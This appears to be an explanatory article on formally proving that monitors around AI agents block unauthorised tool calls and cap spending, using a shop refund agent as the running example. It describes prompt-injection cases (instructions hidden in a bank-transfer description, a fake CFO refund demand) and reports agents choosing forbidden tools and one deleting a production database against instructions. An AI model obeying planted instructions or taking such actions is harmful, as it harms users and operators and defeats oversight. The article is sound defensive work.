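# Formal verification of access-control and spend-limit properties in software that calls AI models

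## The software layer between a model and the outside world

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that software has a stated property. Unlike a test, which checks a program on only some inputs, a proof covers every input. The method applies to many kinds of programs, including those that call large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, and let those models send email, change records or pay out money.

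The program around a language model receives the model's output as data, and ordinary code determines what happens next. Nobody can prove in advance what the model will write, but developers can prove that no unauthorised action reaches an outside service and that spending never exceeds a budget, because both are claims about the ordinary code.

### From a customer's message to a payment

A language model takes in text and returns text. The programmer can also give it a list of operations and the format of their inputs. The model can then return a *tool call*, a structured request to run one of these operations with given arguments. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". The calling program extracts the arguments, runs the operation and sends the result back with the conversation so far. The model then returns another tool call or a final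 answer, and this loop continues until the model makes no more tool calls. A model working in such a loop is called an *agent*.

For example, an online shop might have a customer-service agent that is allowed to refund only the logged-in customer, up to $100 per order and $500 per day in total. The shop also limits spending on model calls to $2 per session. A customer writes that the kettle from order 8812 arrived cracked and asks for the $60 back.

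| Step | What happens | Predictable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The shop's program checks the login and notes which customer the session belongs to | Yes |
| 2 | The program joins the shop's instructions, the list of tools and the customer's message, and sends them to the model | Yes, apart from what the customer wrote |
| 3 | The model returns a reply or a tool call, here `refund(order 8812, $60)` | No |
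| 4 | The program compares the tool call with the shop's rules and its own records | Yes |
| 5 | If the rules allow the refund, the program sends it to the payment company | Yes for the sending, no for the company's response |
| 6 | The program passes the result to the model, which writes an answer to the customer | No |

The ordinary software in this table is the *deterministic layer*. Given the same input and the same state, it always makes the same decision. The state includes the day's earlier refunds, so a $60 refund that passes at 9 a.m. may fail at 5 p.m. if other refunds have used up the $500 daily limit. The written rules are the *policy*, and the *monitor* is the part of the layer that checks each tool call against them in step 4. A *connector* carries an approved call to an outside service, which is the payment company in this example but could be a mail server or a database in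 other systems.

The monitor can trust some of its inputs more than others. The order number and the amount come from the model and could be anything. The customer's identity comes from the login, and the model can neither invent nor alter it. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, in which AWS engineers explain their own rule system, emphasizes this difference. Because a payee named by the model could be wrong, the shop's refund tool has no argument for one. The monitor looks up who placed order 8812 and compares that name with the login, and the connector can pay only that customer.

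At step 6, the model might tell the customer that $90 is on its way. No rule about refunds prevents this, because the guarantees cover only what passes through the connectors, which here means money and not what the model tells the customer.

Anthropic runs web search, web-page retrieval and some code execution on its own servers, so the shop's monitor cannot stop these operations. One request from the shop can set off several searches before the shop's program sees any of them. These tools stay off unless the shop's program enables them. If it does, the shop's proofs about its own layer do not cover them.

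### Why the model counts as untrusted

*Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) uses "execution boundary" for the point between a model choosing an action and the action taking place, and calls this point "the only place enforcement is possible". Engineers who build a monitor there assume that step 3 can produce any tool call, including the worst one.

One reason to treat a model as untrusted is that it can make mistakes. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) reports tests of two small open models on 13 tasks with tools for email, files, databases and industrial settings. With no attacker and no monitor, the smaller model took actions in 40% of runs that the user's request had not authorised. The larger model did so in none of its 78 runs, which is reassuring about that model but doesn't prove that it never would.

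An attacker may also be able to write into the text that the model reads. A model receives the operator's instructions, its stored memory and the results of earlier tool calls as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. Leong (2026) points out in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* that a false claim of authority inside that sequence is just more tokens. *Prompt injection* exploits this by planting instructions in the text, and the attacker doesn't need to talk to the agent. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, put their instructions in the description field of a €0.02 bank transfer and waited for the account's owner to ask about recent transactions. In the shop, an attacker could put them in a delivery note. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Prompt injection is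 not SQL injection*, says the possible damage is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the tools.

Writing a limit into the prompt, such as "never refund more than $100", changes how often the model produces a bad call but does not guarantee that it won't. In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) gave three models 200 tasks in which the best-fitting tool was forbidden. The prompt listed the permitted tools by name and forbade the rest, but the models still picked a forbidden tool in 4%, 11.5% and 37% of the tasks. When a message supposedly from the chief financial officer demanded an urgent refund of $5,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 selected the refund tool although its role was analytics. These models are small or old by now, and the set-up forced them to choose some tool, which probably raised the figures. Uppala then put a proxy outside the model that removed the forbidden tools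 from the list and checked every call a second time. The rate fell to zero for all three models, and it would be zero for any other model, because the proxy's code does not depend on the model's compliance.

In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's production database despite being told to change nothing. No code between the agent and the database enforced that instruction. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* calls for a deterministic check before each tool runs, regardless of how the agent came to call it.

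Newer models resist prompt injection better. Anthropic's figures, reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, show no successful attack on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. They also show a 2.0% attack success rate after 15 attempts in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, compared with 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. However, zero successes in 129 independent trials are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to 2.3%, and the rate could be higher in practice because real attackers do not pick their scenarios at random.

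A monitor controls which of a model's proposed actions are carried out. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) separates probabilistic controls, which detect attacks and reduce risk, from deterministic ones such as transaction limits, which bound what can happen. In the experiment by Aljumaily and colleagues, with the strictest monitor in place, the two models proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of attacks, and the action went through in 1.3% and 7.7%. All the actions that got through came from one task, in which the attacker wanted a false status report. The agent had permission to write the report, and the monitor could not judge whether it was true.

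Leong found the same limit with an agent that deletes files. All 83 attempts to delete something outside the permitted scope failed, but an attacker who held a valid permission caused deletions inside the scope in 31 of 42 trials. Similarly, a customer who lies to the shop about a cracked kettle may well get the $60 refund. The deterministic layer can guarantee that refunds don't exceed $100 on that order or $500 that day, but not that any particular refund was deserved.

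Instead of relying on the model's discretion, the shop could use fixed workflows or human approval, both of which AWS considers. Fixed workflows remove the uncertainty, but also most of the reason for using a model. Human approval wears reviewers out when it is the main control. Both are useful for particular operations, but the rest still need a check.

### Two kinds of spending

In the example, the $500 limit caps the money that leaves through a connector, while the $2 limit caps what the shop pays the model's provider. Providers charge by the token. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A call with 10,000 tokens in and 500 out costs $0.08 + $0.02 = $0.10, so $2 pays for twenty such calls. In practice it pays for fewer, because the program resends the whole growing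 conversation at each turn of the loop.

Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), in *Agent Money Benchmark*, add the two together. They gave agents a wallet and a budget for buying data, and wrote the cost of a task as

C = D + Σ (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price),

where D is what the agent paid to sellers and the sum runs over all model calls. The budget capped D alone. On 76 research questions, Claude Fable 5.2 spent an average of $0.0068 on data and $2.20 on model calls, so the budget governed about 0.3% of the bill. A refund agent has the opposite proportions, perhaps twenty cents of model calls for a $60 refund. In either case a limit on one kind of spending leaves the other open.

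Refunds and spending on model calls also reach the deterministic layer by different routes. A refund arrives as a tool call that contains the amount, so the monitor can compare it with the limit before the refund is issued. The program makes model calls itself, in step 2, and the price of each depends on the length of an answer that does not exist yet. A monitor that inspects only tool calls will miss this spending.

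An agent can stay within its budget and still waste money. When a simulated seller in the benchmark asked for a second payment for data that the agent had already bought, agents paid again in 52 of 108 encounters. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in one task and spent only $0.013 of its $0.024 budget. Preventing the second payment requires a separate rule about receipts.

### Four means of proof

Tests can miss failures that their cases don't cover. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes automatic checks of whether an agent had finished its work. The checks rejected all 209 pieces of work that the researchers had deliberately spoiled. The researchers then froze the checks and spoiled the work in new ways, and the checks accepted 23.3% of it. A proof does not require anyone to think of the right case, but it does require a correct statement of what to prove. Four kinds of tool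 can produce such proofs.

An *SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver* decides whether any values satisfy a logical formula, and returns such values if they exist. Suppose the shop's policy permits a refund when the order belongs to the logged-in customer, earlier refunds on the order plus the new amount total at most $100, and the day's total stays within $500. A tester tries $60, $100 and $101 on a fresh order and gets the right decision each time. An engineer instead asks the solver for a permitted refund of more than $100, and it returns a new refund of $150 with earlier refunds of −$50, which add up to $100. The policy didn't require refunds to be positive, so a refund of −$50 could be approved first and make room for the larger one. Once the policy requires a positive amount, earlier refunds can't total less than zero. Given that fact, the solver finds no permitted refund above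 $100, and this result holds for every amount and every order.

Other faults occur only when events happen in a particular order. A *model checker* takes a description of a system and searches its reachable states for violations. (The "model" is that description, not a language model.) Suppose the shop has refunded $400 today and two requests for $100 arrive together. For each request, the program reads the day's total and compares it with the limit, then pays and updates the total. These four steps can interleave in six ways. In two of them, one request finishes before the other begins, and the program correctly refuses the second. In the other four, both requests read $400, both pass, and the day's total reaches $600. A test may well run in a harmless order every time. The model checker tries all six and prints a sequence that leads to the fault. However, the description must have a manageable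 number of states, which usually means a few requests and small numbers.

To cover an unlimited number of refunds, the shop needs a proof rather than a search. A *proof assistant*, such as Lean, is a program for writing proofs that mechanically checks every step. The typical proof relies on an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and after every step. Assume that the program handles one refund at a time, and let t be the day's total. At the start t = 0, which is at most 500. At each request for an amount a, the program either refuses and leaves t unchanged, or first confirms that t + a ≤ 500 and then sets t to t + a. Either way t is still at most 500, so the limit holds after any number of refunds, whereas testing a thousand refunds doesn't show that the next one will stay within it. An untrusted AI model can write the proof, since the proof assistant rejects faulty steps no matter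 who wrote them. Anthropic reports that its newest models formalized the famously long proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

The last tool, the *type system*, is one that many programmers already use daily. It is a set of rules by which a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, classifies values and rejects code that misuses them. Most type systems stop a programmer from adding a number to a name. The one in the language Rust can also ensure that code uses a value at most once. In *Token Budgets* (2026), the program gives a sub-agent part of the budget as a Rust value, and code that copies that value or spends it twice does not compile. The compiler checks all the code before the program starts, whereas a test would catch the double use only if it ran the code responsible. The rule does not check arithmetic, though. A function that splits a $2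 budget into two parts of $1.50 each would still compile, and preventing that requires a check at run time or a proof by one of the other methods.

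## What the two properties say

A solver or proof assistant needs an exact statement, and "no unauthorised action reaches an outside service" isn't exact yet. Suppose the shop's manager switches off refunds while one is on its way to the payment company. Whether that refund was unauthorised depends on which moment counts, and the statement doesn't specify one.

### Traces, safety properties and invariants

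A *trace* is the sequence of events in one run of the system. A short trace for the cracked kettle has four events: the model requests `refund(order 8812, $60)`, the monitor allows it, the connector receives it, and the payment company confirms the payment. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) sets out rules for agents that probe websites for security holes. Each event in its traces includes the kind of effect, its parameters, the time and the agent responsible, and the monitor checks each new event against the trace so far. If the limit is 10,000 web requests, the monitor allows the 10,000th and refuses the 10,001st.

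A *safety property* is a statement that something bad never happens in any trace. More exactly, every trace that violates the property has a finite opening part, called a *bad prefix*, that violates it however the trace continues. "The shop never refunds more than $500 in a day" is a safety property, since the payment that takes the total to $501 completes a bad prefix. "Every customer with a valid claim eventually gets a refund" is not a safety property, because the refund could still arrive however long the customer has waited, so no finite part of the trace is a bad prefix. It is a *liveness property*, a statement that something good eventually happens.

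Engineers usually prove a safety property by finding an invariant, such as t ≤ 500, where t is the total spent so far that day. An invariant refers only to the current state, so the state must include any history the property depends on, in this case the running total t.

### The access guarantee

The guarantee about access is this:

> In every trace, whenever a connector receives a call, the policy in force at that moment allows that call with those exact arguments in the current state.

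The access-control property requires that when a connector receives operation f with arguments a at event i, Πᵢ(f, a, σᵢ) = allow, where Πᵢ is the policy in force and σᵢ is the state just before event i. This is a safety property, and its bad prefixes end with a connector receiving a forbidden call.

The words about arguments rule out checking one value and acting on another. For example, a monitor might approve $60, but the code that builds the payment might then reread the amount from the model's message, interpret the number format differently, and get $6,000. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) avoid this in *Agenra* by storing each value once under a name, where it can't be changed. The agent can pass only names, and the check and the tool use the same stored value, so an agent can't get approval for a public summary and then send the private report.

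For a monitor that handles calls one at a time, the proof is a short induction. An empty trace of received calls contains no forbidden call. At each new request, the monitor either refuses, which leaves the trace unchanged, or confirms that the policy allows the call, in which case the trace grows by one allowed call. David and colleagues checked the proof in Lean. It assumes nothing about the model, so it holds whether or not the model has been hijacked. The proof is nearly trivial because the monitor checks the same condition that the theorem is about. The difficulty lies in the assumptions, mainly that every effect passes through the monitor and that the monitor's description of each effect is accurate.

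The same induction can show that a written policy has the consequences its author wanted. In *Tether* (2026), a language model drafts Lean proofs about a 24-rule policy, including a proof that secret data never reaches the agent. Lean checks the proofs, and the results hold for traces of any length.

The model attempts a refund, the deterministic layer dispatches it to a connector, and the payment company completes it. The guarantee applies at dispatch, because an attempt to refund $5,000 violates nothing if the monitor refuses it, and by completion the money is gone. Rules about results can't be checked before completion. The monitor in *Soteria* (2026) adds each proposed call to the trace without a result, evaluates every safety rule on the longer trace, and blocks the call if a rule fails. After the tool has run, the monitor adds the result and evaluates the rules that depend on it. If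 the shop had a rule that the payment company's receipt must show the right amount, such a monitor could detect a breach but couldn't undo it.

Suppose the monitor approves a refund at 14:00:02, the manager withdraws the permission at 14:00:03, and the connector receives the call at 14:00:04. That is a violation, because the policy at the moment of receipt forbids the call. If the connector had received the call at 14:00:02 and the payment company had paid at 14:00:05, there would be no violation, even though the payment came after the withdrawal. A weaker definition could use the policy at the moment of the check, but then a call could wait in a queue for an hour and go out after the permission was withdrawn. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) requires the runtime to check permissions again at dispatch rather than rely on an earlier approval, though Zhang reports a known exception in the implementation.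 Even a second check leaves a small gap unless nobody can withdraw the permission between that check and the hand-over.

### The spend guarantee and its proof

The guarantee about money is shorter:

> At every point in every trace, the total of all charges is at most B.

Here, a charge is money that an outside party has taken, whatever the shop's records show. The spend limit B is $500 per day for refunds and $2 per session for model calls.

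A program that records each cost only when it is billed can't guarantee that it will stay within its spend limit. If it has spent $1.90 of the $2, it still has money left, so it makes another call, which costs $0.15 and brings the total to $2.05. In *Token Budgets*, Khan ran a retry loop with a cap of $0.02 on five existing set-ups that either counted steps or checked the cost after each call. All five overspent in all 30 runs, while a program that set the money aside beforehand never did. The 30 runs were near-identical repeats, so they amount to roughly one test per set-up, but the cause of the overspending is clear enough.

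*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires its limits to hold at every instant, including while an action is under way. In its example of a travel agent with €2,000 to spend, the total counts commitments, and the amount of each booking is the most the hotel can charge, including fees.

A small machine with three operations is enough to prove the spend guarantee. Its ledger has two numbers, *spent* and *held*, which both start at 0. *Held* is the sum of the open reservations, which are upper bounds set aside for calls whose cost isn't known yet.

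| Operation | Condition | Effect on the ledger | Change in spent + held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve r | r ≥ 0 and spent + held + r ≤ B | held rises by r | rises by r |
| Settle a reservation r at cost c | 0 ≤ c ≤ r | held falls by r, spent rises by c | falls by r − c |
| Release a reservation r | the call certainly never started | held falls by r | falls by r |

If the condition for reserving fails, the program refuses the call and the ledger stays as it is. The invariant is

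spent + held ≤ B.

At the start the sum is 0, which is at most B. Now suppose the invariant holds and the machine takes one more step.

- After a reservation the sum is spent + held + r, and the program has just confirmed that this is at most B.
- After a settlement the sum is (spent + c) + (held − r) = (spent + held) − (r − c). Since c ≤ r, the sum hasn't risen.
- After a release the sum is (spent + held) − r, which is no larger than before because r ≥ 0.

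Every step therefore preserves the invariant, so by induction it holds after any number of steps. Held is never negative, so spent alone is also at most B. This bound requires r ≥ 0, because if the program accepted a reservation of −$50, held could fall to −$50 and spent could reach $550 while their sum stayed at $500.

So far this is a fact about the ledger. To get to the real charges, add up what the calls have cost. Each settled call cost the c that the ledger recorded, each open call has cost at most its r so far, and each released call cost nothing. Therefore

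real charges ≤ spent + held ≤ B,

and this is true while calls are running as well as between them.

Suppose a session has spent $1.70 and the program is about to make two model calls at once, each costing at most $0.20. The first reservation brings spent plus held to $1.90. The second would bring it to $2.10, which is over the limit, so the program refuses it. The first call then finishes and costs $0.08, which leaves spent at $1.78 and held at $0. The program can now retry the second call, since $1.78 + $0.20 is within the limit.

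The proof requires that no call costs more than its reservation, that the ledger matches the real charges, and that each operation is indivisible. If another request could read the ledger between the comparison and the update, two $100 refunds could again both pass on a total of $400. Khan proves a similar bound for model calls and breaks these premises down into four, none of which concerns the model's intentions: the estimate must cover every input token that the provider bills, the provider must stop at the requested output length, the cost it reports must be no lower than the cost it bills, and its prices must not change during the session.

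The condition on releases is easy to get wrong. Suppose the shop has refunded $440 today and reserves $60 for another refund. The payment company pays it, but its reply gets lost. If the program treats the silence as failure and releases the $60, it can approve a further refund of $60. Once that is paid, the ledger stands at exactly $500 and has satisfied the invariant throughout, but the shop has paid out $560.

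Zhang gives such a call the status "unknown". The runtime must not treat a missing reply as proof that nothing happened, and must not blindly resend the call. It can request a receipt if the provider supports that. In the small machine, the program either keeps the unknown call's reservation or settles the call at the full r. Shivakumar and colleagues are similarly cautious with permissions that an agent may use a fixed number of times, counting an approved attempt as a use even if the tool fails. This approach may waste some of the budget.

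### Per call, per day and per 24 hours

The shop limits refunds to $100 per order, which is stricter than a limit of $100 per call. Two refunds of $60 on order 8812 would each pass the per-call limit, but together they exceed the per-order limit. A per-call limit would be the simplest kind, because the monitor could check it from the amount alone. To check the per-order limit, the machine keeps a separate ledger for each order.

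A daily limit needs a definition of the day. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) analyses a daily cap on transfers in which a trusted clock dates each transfer and the monitor keeps one total for each recipient and date. The clock must be trusted because an agent that could choose the date could avoid the cap by always choosing a new one. The shop also has to specify whether a refund counts on the day it is dispatched or the day it is paid. Suppose the shop dispatches a refund at 23:59 and the payment company pays it at 00:01. If the ledger counts the refund on the day of dispatch, the proof holds for each day separately, but the payment company's statement may show $560 for the second day.

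Even once the day is defined, the limit allows $500 just before midnight and $500 just after. The shop could prevent this by limiting refunds in any 24-hour period. The ledger would then have to record each refund's time and drop the refund after 24 hours. Dropping an entry only lowers the sum, so the induction still works if the times are right. Suppose the program dates $500 of refunds by their reservation, at 09:00 on Monday, and the payment company pays them at 09:20. The program drops them at 09:00 on Tuesday and pays out another $500 at 09:05, so $1,000 has left within 24 hours. The program can avoid this by dating each refund by its settlement, which comes after the payment, and never dropping a refund that is still open. David and colleagues leave such sliding windows out of the part they checked in Lean, where totals never fall.

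### A monitor that refuses everything

Both guarantees hold for a monitor that refuses every call, because no connector receives any call, forbidden or not, and total charges stay at zero. The proof would succeed even though the shop could not issue any refunds.

Ray distinguishes two properties of a monitor. A monitor is *sound* if every trace it allows complies with the policy, and *transparent* if it never blocks or alters a call in a compliant trace. A monitor that refuses every call is sound but not transparent. Ray's experiments include a less extreme case, in which a small language model judged another small model's tool calls. Over 949 episodes, successful attacks fell from 4.7% to 0.4%. But the judge also blocked 78% of calls, and the share of tasks that the agent completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%, so the attack figures alone overstate how well the judge worked.

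A monitor with exact rules can be both sound and transparent for refunds, because the amount is known in advance. This is impossible for model calls. Suppose $0.15 is left and the next call will cost between $0.05 and $0.20. Allowing the call may exceed the limit, while refusing it may block a call that would have fit. The monitor refuses in such cases, so the looser its cost estimates are, the more calls it blocks that would have stayed within the limit.

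A budget can also block work by stopping it halfway. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that if a program halts at its limit and saves nothing, the next run starts from the beginning with the same budget. A task that needs more than one budget then never finishes, however many runs the owner pays for. They reserve part of the budget for a last turn in which the agent records what it has done. The reserve counts toward the limit, so the proof about the total stays the same. In the shop, ten cents of the $2 could pay for a note to a human colleague.

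Neither property implies the other, so usefulness needs its own check. Shivakumar and colleagues search a finite model of the task for forbidden emails and, separately, for a way to deliver the report. In one of their tests, raising the email limit preserved every existing workflow but also allowed a second email where the task permitted only one.

### What a run-time monitor can enforce

*Soteria* checks at the end of each task whether every required event happened. By then the monitor can only report a failure, and there is a theoretical reason it can't do much more.

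Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies mechanisms, such as firewalls and operating-system access checks, that monitor a running program step by step and stop it before it breaks a rule. Such a mechanism has information only about the current run so far, so it can't compare that run with other possible runs. The rule must therefore be one that each run satisfies or breaks by itself. Because the program might stop at any moment, later steps can't be assumed to correct a violation, so the mechanism must reject any partial run that breaks the rule, along with all its continuations. Any rejection happens after finitely many steps. Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties, so no monitor of this kind can enforce any other rule exactly.

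Access rules pass this test, including rules that depend on earlier actions (Basin et al., 2012). A ban on leaking information fails it, because whether a message reveals a secret depends on what the program would have sent in other runs, where the secret was different. A monitor can still enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on all messages after the program has read a secret file.

In Schneider's example from commerce, a monitor can stop a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except deliver the service. It can't make the seller deliver, because the seller can do nothing. Similarly, the shop's monitor can't guarantee that every approved refund eventually arrives.

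The refund requirement becomes a safety property if it has a deadline. If the refund must arrive within five days, a violation can be detected at the end of the fifth day. The monitor still can't enforce the deadline, because it would have to stop time from passing. Schneider uses the same argument to show that monitors can't enforce some safety properties. A monitor can enforce a safety property only if it can prevent the step that completes a violation. This also limits the spend guarantee. The monitor can block a refund but not a monthly fee that the model's provider takes automatically, so the shop must subtract that fee from B beforehand.

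Later researchers gave monitors more power by letting them delay actions. For example, such a monitor can enforce the rule that every payment must eventually have a confirmation by holding each payment until its confirmation arrives, then releasing both. Ray shows that a monitor can't enforce this rule if it must decide on each payment at once and can't reverse the decision, because refusing the payment blocks a run in which the confirmation would have come, and allowing it risks a run in which the confirmation never comes. For any policy that at least one trace satisfies, Ray proves that a sound and transparent monitor of this more limited kind exists exactly when the policy is a safety property and the monitor can compute, from the calls so far, whether the next one would complete a bad prefix.

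Schneider's result means that several monitors in a row enforce all their rules together, so the shop can write and prove the per-order and daily limits separately.

### A question that no algorithm can answer

A monitor allows or blocks calls one at a time. Before the system starts, an engineer may also want to know whether any sequence of events could give a permission to the wrong party. This would matter if the shop's agent could create sub-agents and pass permissions to them.

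Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied this question in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) using a table called the *access matrix*. It has a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. A command tests whether certain rights are in the table and, if they are, enters or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. A right *leaks* when a command enters it into a cell that didn't contain it. The system is safe for a right if no sequence of commands starting from the given table leaks that right.

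Harrison and colleagues proved that this question is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm gives the correct answer for every system. Their proof uses the table to simulate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model that can carry out any algorithm. The machine has a tape divided into cells that hold symbols. The proof represents each cell as a subject that owns the subject for the next cell. The symbol in the cell becomes a right that the subject has over itself, and the machine's current state becomes another right, which marks the cell where the machine is working. Each move of the machine becomes a command that deletes some rights and adds others. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates a new subject. One particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can decide for every machine whether that happens.

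In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found and repaired two mistakes in the original paper. They also question its definition of a leak, which counts a right as leaked if one command deletes it from a cell and another puts it back, even though the subject had the right from the start. They consider several definitions that seem closer to what people mean by safety, and the question remains undecidable under those too.

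Monitoring is still easy, since it takes only looking up one cell of the table or comparing one refund with a limit. David and colleagues find the same contrast with agents' tools. Their monitor can always decide whether to allow a given action, but no algorithm can decide, for every tool written in a general-purpose programming language, whether the tool will ever attempt a forbidden action.

Designers avoid the undecidable question by restricting the rules. Harrison and colleagues found an algorithm for systems in which each command performs a single operation, though they admit that such systems aren't realistic, because even creating a file and making someone its owner takes two operations. If no command can create subjects or objects, the table has finitely many possible states and the question becomes decidable. It is still as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable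 amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast general method for such problems. According to *Foundational Results*, a chapter of a security textbook, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system with better-chosen restrictions in the same year, for which the time to decide safety grows only in proportion to the system's size.

The shop's policy has no commands that grant rights, which are the source of undecidability in the access matrix, but counters can reintroduce it. Ray shows that it is undecidable whether a policy can ever refuse anything if its rules can raise and lower two counters and test them for zero. The question is decidable if the counters only rise and the rules compare them only with fixed numbers. Once a daily total has passed $500, its exact value no longer matters, so an algorithm can treat all larger totals as one value. It also needs to examine only one recipient, because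 the recipients' totals don't affect each other.

The budget machine falls outside this class because `held` decreases at every settlement, but its proof is still valid. When a question is undecidable, no single algorithm can answer it for all systems. Harrison and colleagues point out that someone may still be able to prove that a particular system is safe, and the induction on `spent + held` does this for one ledger.

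## Proving facts about rules that judge each call alone

Many useful rules neither grant rights nor keep counters, so the undecidable questions don't arise for them. For example, a $100 limit on a single refund depends only on the current call, and an SMT solver can check such a rule against every call a model could produce.

### From a rule to a formula

The shop's rule for a single refund has three conditions. The logged-in customer must have placed the order, the amount must be positive, and it must be at most $100. In Cedar, an open-source language for access rules that AWS developed, the rule looks like this, with amounts in whole dollars:

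```
permit (
  principal is Customer,
  action == Action::"Refund",
  resource is Order
)
when {
  resource.customer == principal &&
  context.amount > 0 &&
  context.amount <= 100
};
```

The *principal* is whoever makes the request, here the logged-in customer. The *resource* is the order, and the *context* holds any other facts about the request. The shop's program fills in all three before it consults the policy, and only the order number and the amount come from the model.

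To translate the rule, let *user* be the logged-in customer, *owner* the customer who placed the order, and *a* the amount. With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the rule becomes

Standard = (owner = user) ∧ (a > 0) ∧ (a ≤ 100).

A request is a choice of values for the three variables, and the rule allows it exactly when the formula is true.

Suppose that a colleague later adds a goodwill rule, so that the agent can hand out small refunds without fuss:

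```
permit (
  principal is Customer,
  action == Action::"Refund",
  resource is Order
)
when {
  context.amount > 0 &&
  context.amount <= 20
};
```

As a formula, this is

Goodwill = (a > 0) ∧ (a ≤ 20).

Cedar allows a request if at least one permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does. The shop has no forbid rules yet, so its whole policy is Standard ∨ Goodwill.

### A proof and a counterexample

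To check a requirement, an engineer joins the policy's formula to the opposite of the requirement and asks the solver whether any values satisfy both. For the requirement that no refund exceeds $100, the query is

(Standard ∨ Goodwill) ∧ (a > 100).

The solver begins by ignoring the arithmetic and treating each comparison as a switch that is on or off. The query requires a > 100 to be on, which turns a ≤ 100 off, so Standard fails. Goodwill must then hold, which turns a ≤ 20 on. A separate procedure for arithmetic checks whether a > 100 and a ≤ 20 can be true together. They can't, so the solver records the combination as impossible and looks for another way to set the switches. There is none, so it returns `unsat` ("unsatisfiable"), which means that no request for more than $100 can pass.

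The shop also requires that nobody gets a refund on someone else's order. In the standard input language for SMT solvers, the query is

```
(declare-sort Customer 0)
(declare-const user Customer)
(declare-const owner Customer)
(declare-const a Int)
(define-fun standard () Bool
  (and (= owner user) (> a 0) (<= a 100)))
(define-fun goodwill () Bool
  (and (> a 0) (<= a 20)))
(assert (or standard goodwill))
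(assert (not (= owner user)))
(check-sat)
(get-model)
```

This time the solver returns `sat`, with values such as a = 20 and two different customers for *user* and *owner*. The colleague forgot to repeat the ownership condition, so a customer, Ana, could get a $20 refund on Ben's order. Each rule looks reasonable by itself, and a tester who tried only Ana's own orders would never notice the mistake.

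The obvious repair is to add the missing condition to the goodwill rule. A sturdier one is a forbid rule:

```
forbid (
  principal is Customer,
  action == Action::"Refund",
  resource is Order
)
unless { resource.customer == principal };
```

The policy is now (Standard ∨ Goodwill) ∧ (owner = user). This contradicts owner ≠ user, whatever the permit rules contain. The shop can therefore add permit rules without proving this requirement again, as long as nobody weakens the forbid rule. The solver can also detect that, with either repair, the goodwill rule has no effect, because customers could already get up to $100 on their own orders.

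AWS used such queries on its cloud services long before it applied them to agents. Its security chief, Steve Schmidt, says this began about a decade ago (EconoTimes, *AWS Uses Automated Reasoning to Verify AI-Agent Access Controls*, 2026). *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives two examples, IAM Access Analyzer, which determines who can reach a customer's resources, and S3 Block Public Access, which checks whether a storage bucket is open to the internet. A bucket is open if some request from a stranger satisfies its policy, so the question has the same form as the one about Ana and Ben.

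### What Cedar leaves out

*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) presents a language meant to be analysed as well as executed. According to the Cedar reference guide, a program sends an authorisation request to the Cedar engine, which returns "allow" or "deny", and the program then carries out the operation or returns an error. Cedar denies any request that no permit rule matches. A matching forbid rule overrides every permit rule, and the order of the rules does not matter.

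Cedar has no loops, and its rules can't store or change anything, so every policy can be translated into a single finite formula. A loop might run any number of times, so no formula of fixed size would describe it in general. A rule that changed stored data would need a new formula after each change. In *Cedar*, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts the open-source project, describes analysis of the language as sound, complete and decidable.

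AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes the two parts of the analysis software, a compiler that turns policies into formulas and a solver, such as cvc5, that decides them. AWS wrote the compiler in Lean and used Lean to prove it sound and complete. *Soundness* means that if the analysis finds no violation, none exists. *Completeness* means that if it reports a violation, the policy would allow an offending request. An unsound analysis could miss the request about Ben's order, while an incomplete one could raise false alarms until engineers stopped reading them.

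The Lean proofs cover the translation but not the solver or the engine that evaluates policies in production, so both remain in the trusted base. The Cedar project checks the engine by running it on large numbers of random inputs.

If a rule causes an error by referring to a field that the request doesn't have, Cedar skips the rule, even if it is a forbid rule. The shop's ban could therefore fail to block an order with no recorded customer. Cedar's validator guards against such cases by checking each rule against a *schema*, a description of the fields that each kind of request must or may have.

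Even a correct analysis covers only the values in the request. An AWS example, meant to show that the order of rules doesn't matter, permits refunds under $500 and forbids them more than 90 days after the order date. Cedar has no clock, so the surrounding program supplies the current time, but the rule reads the order date from the tool's input, which the model writes. An agent could therefore get a year-old order refunded by stating yesterday's date. If the engineer uses separate variables for the stated and real dates and asks for an allowed refund on an order that is really too old, the solver immediately finds one, but it finds none if a single variable represents both dates. The shop can avoid the problem by taking the date from its own database, as it does with the customer.

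### Comparing an old policy with a new one

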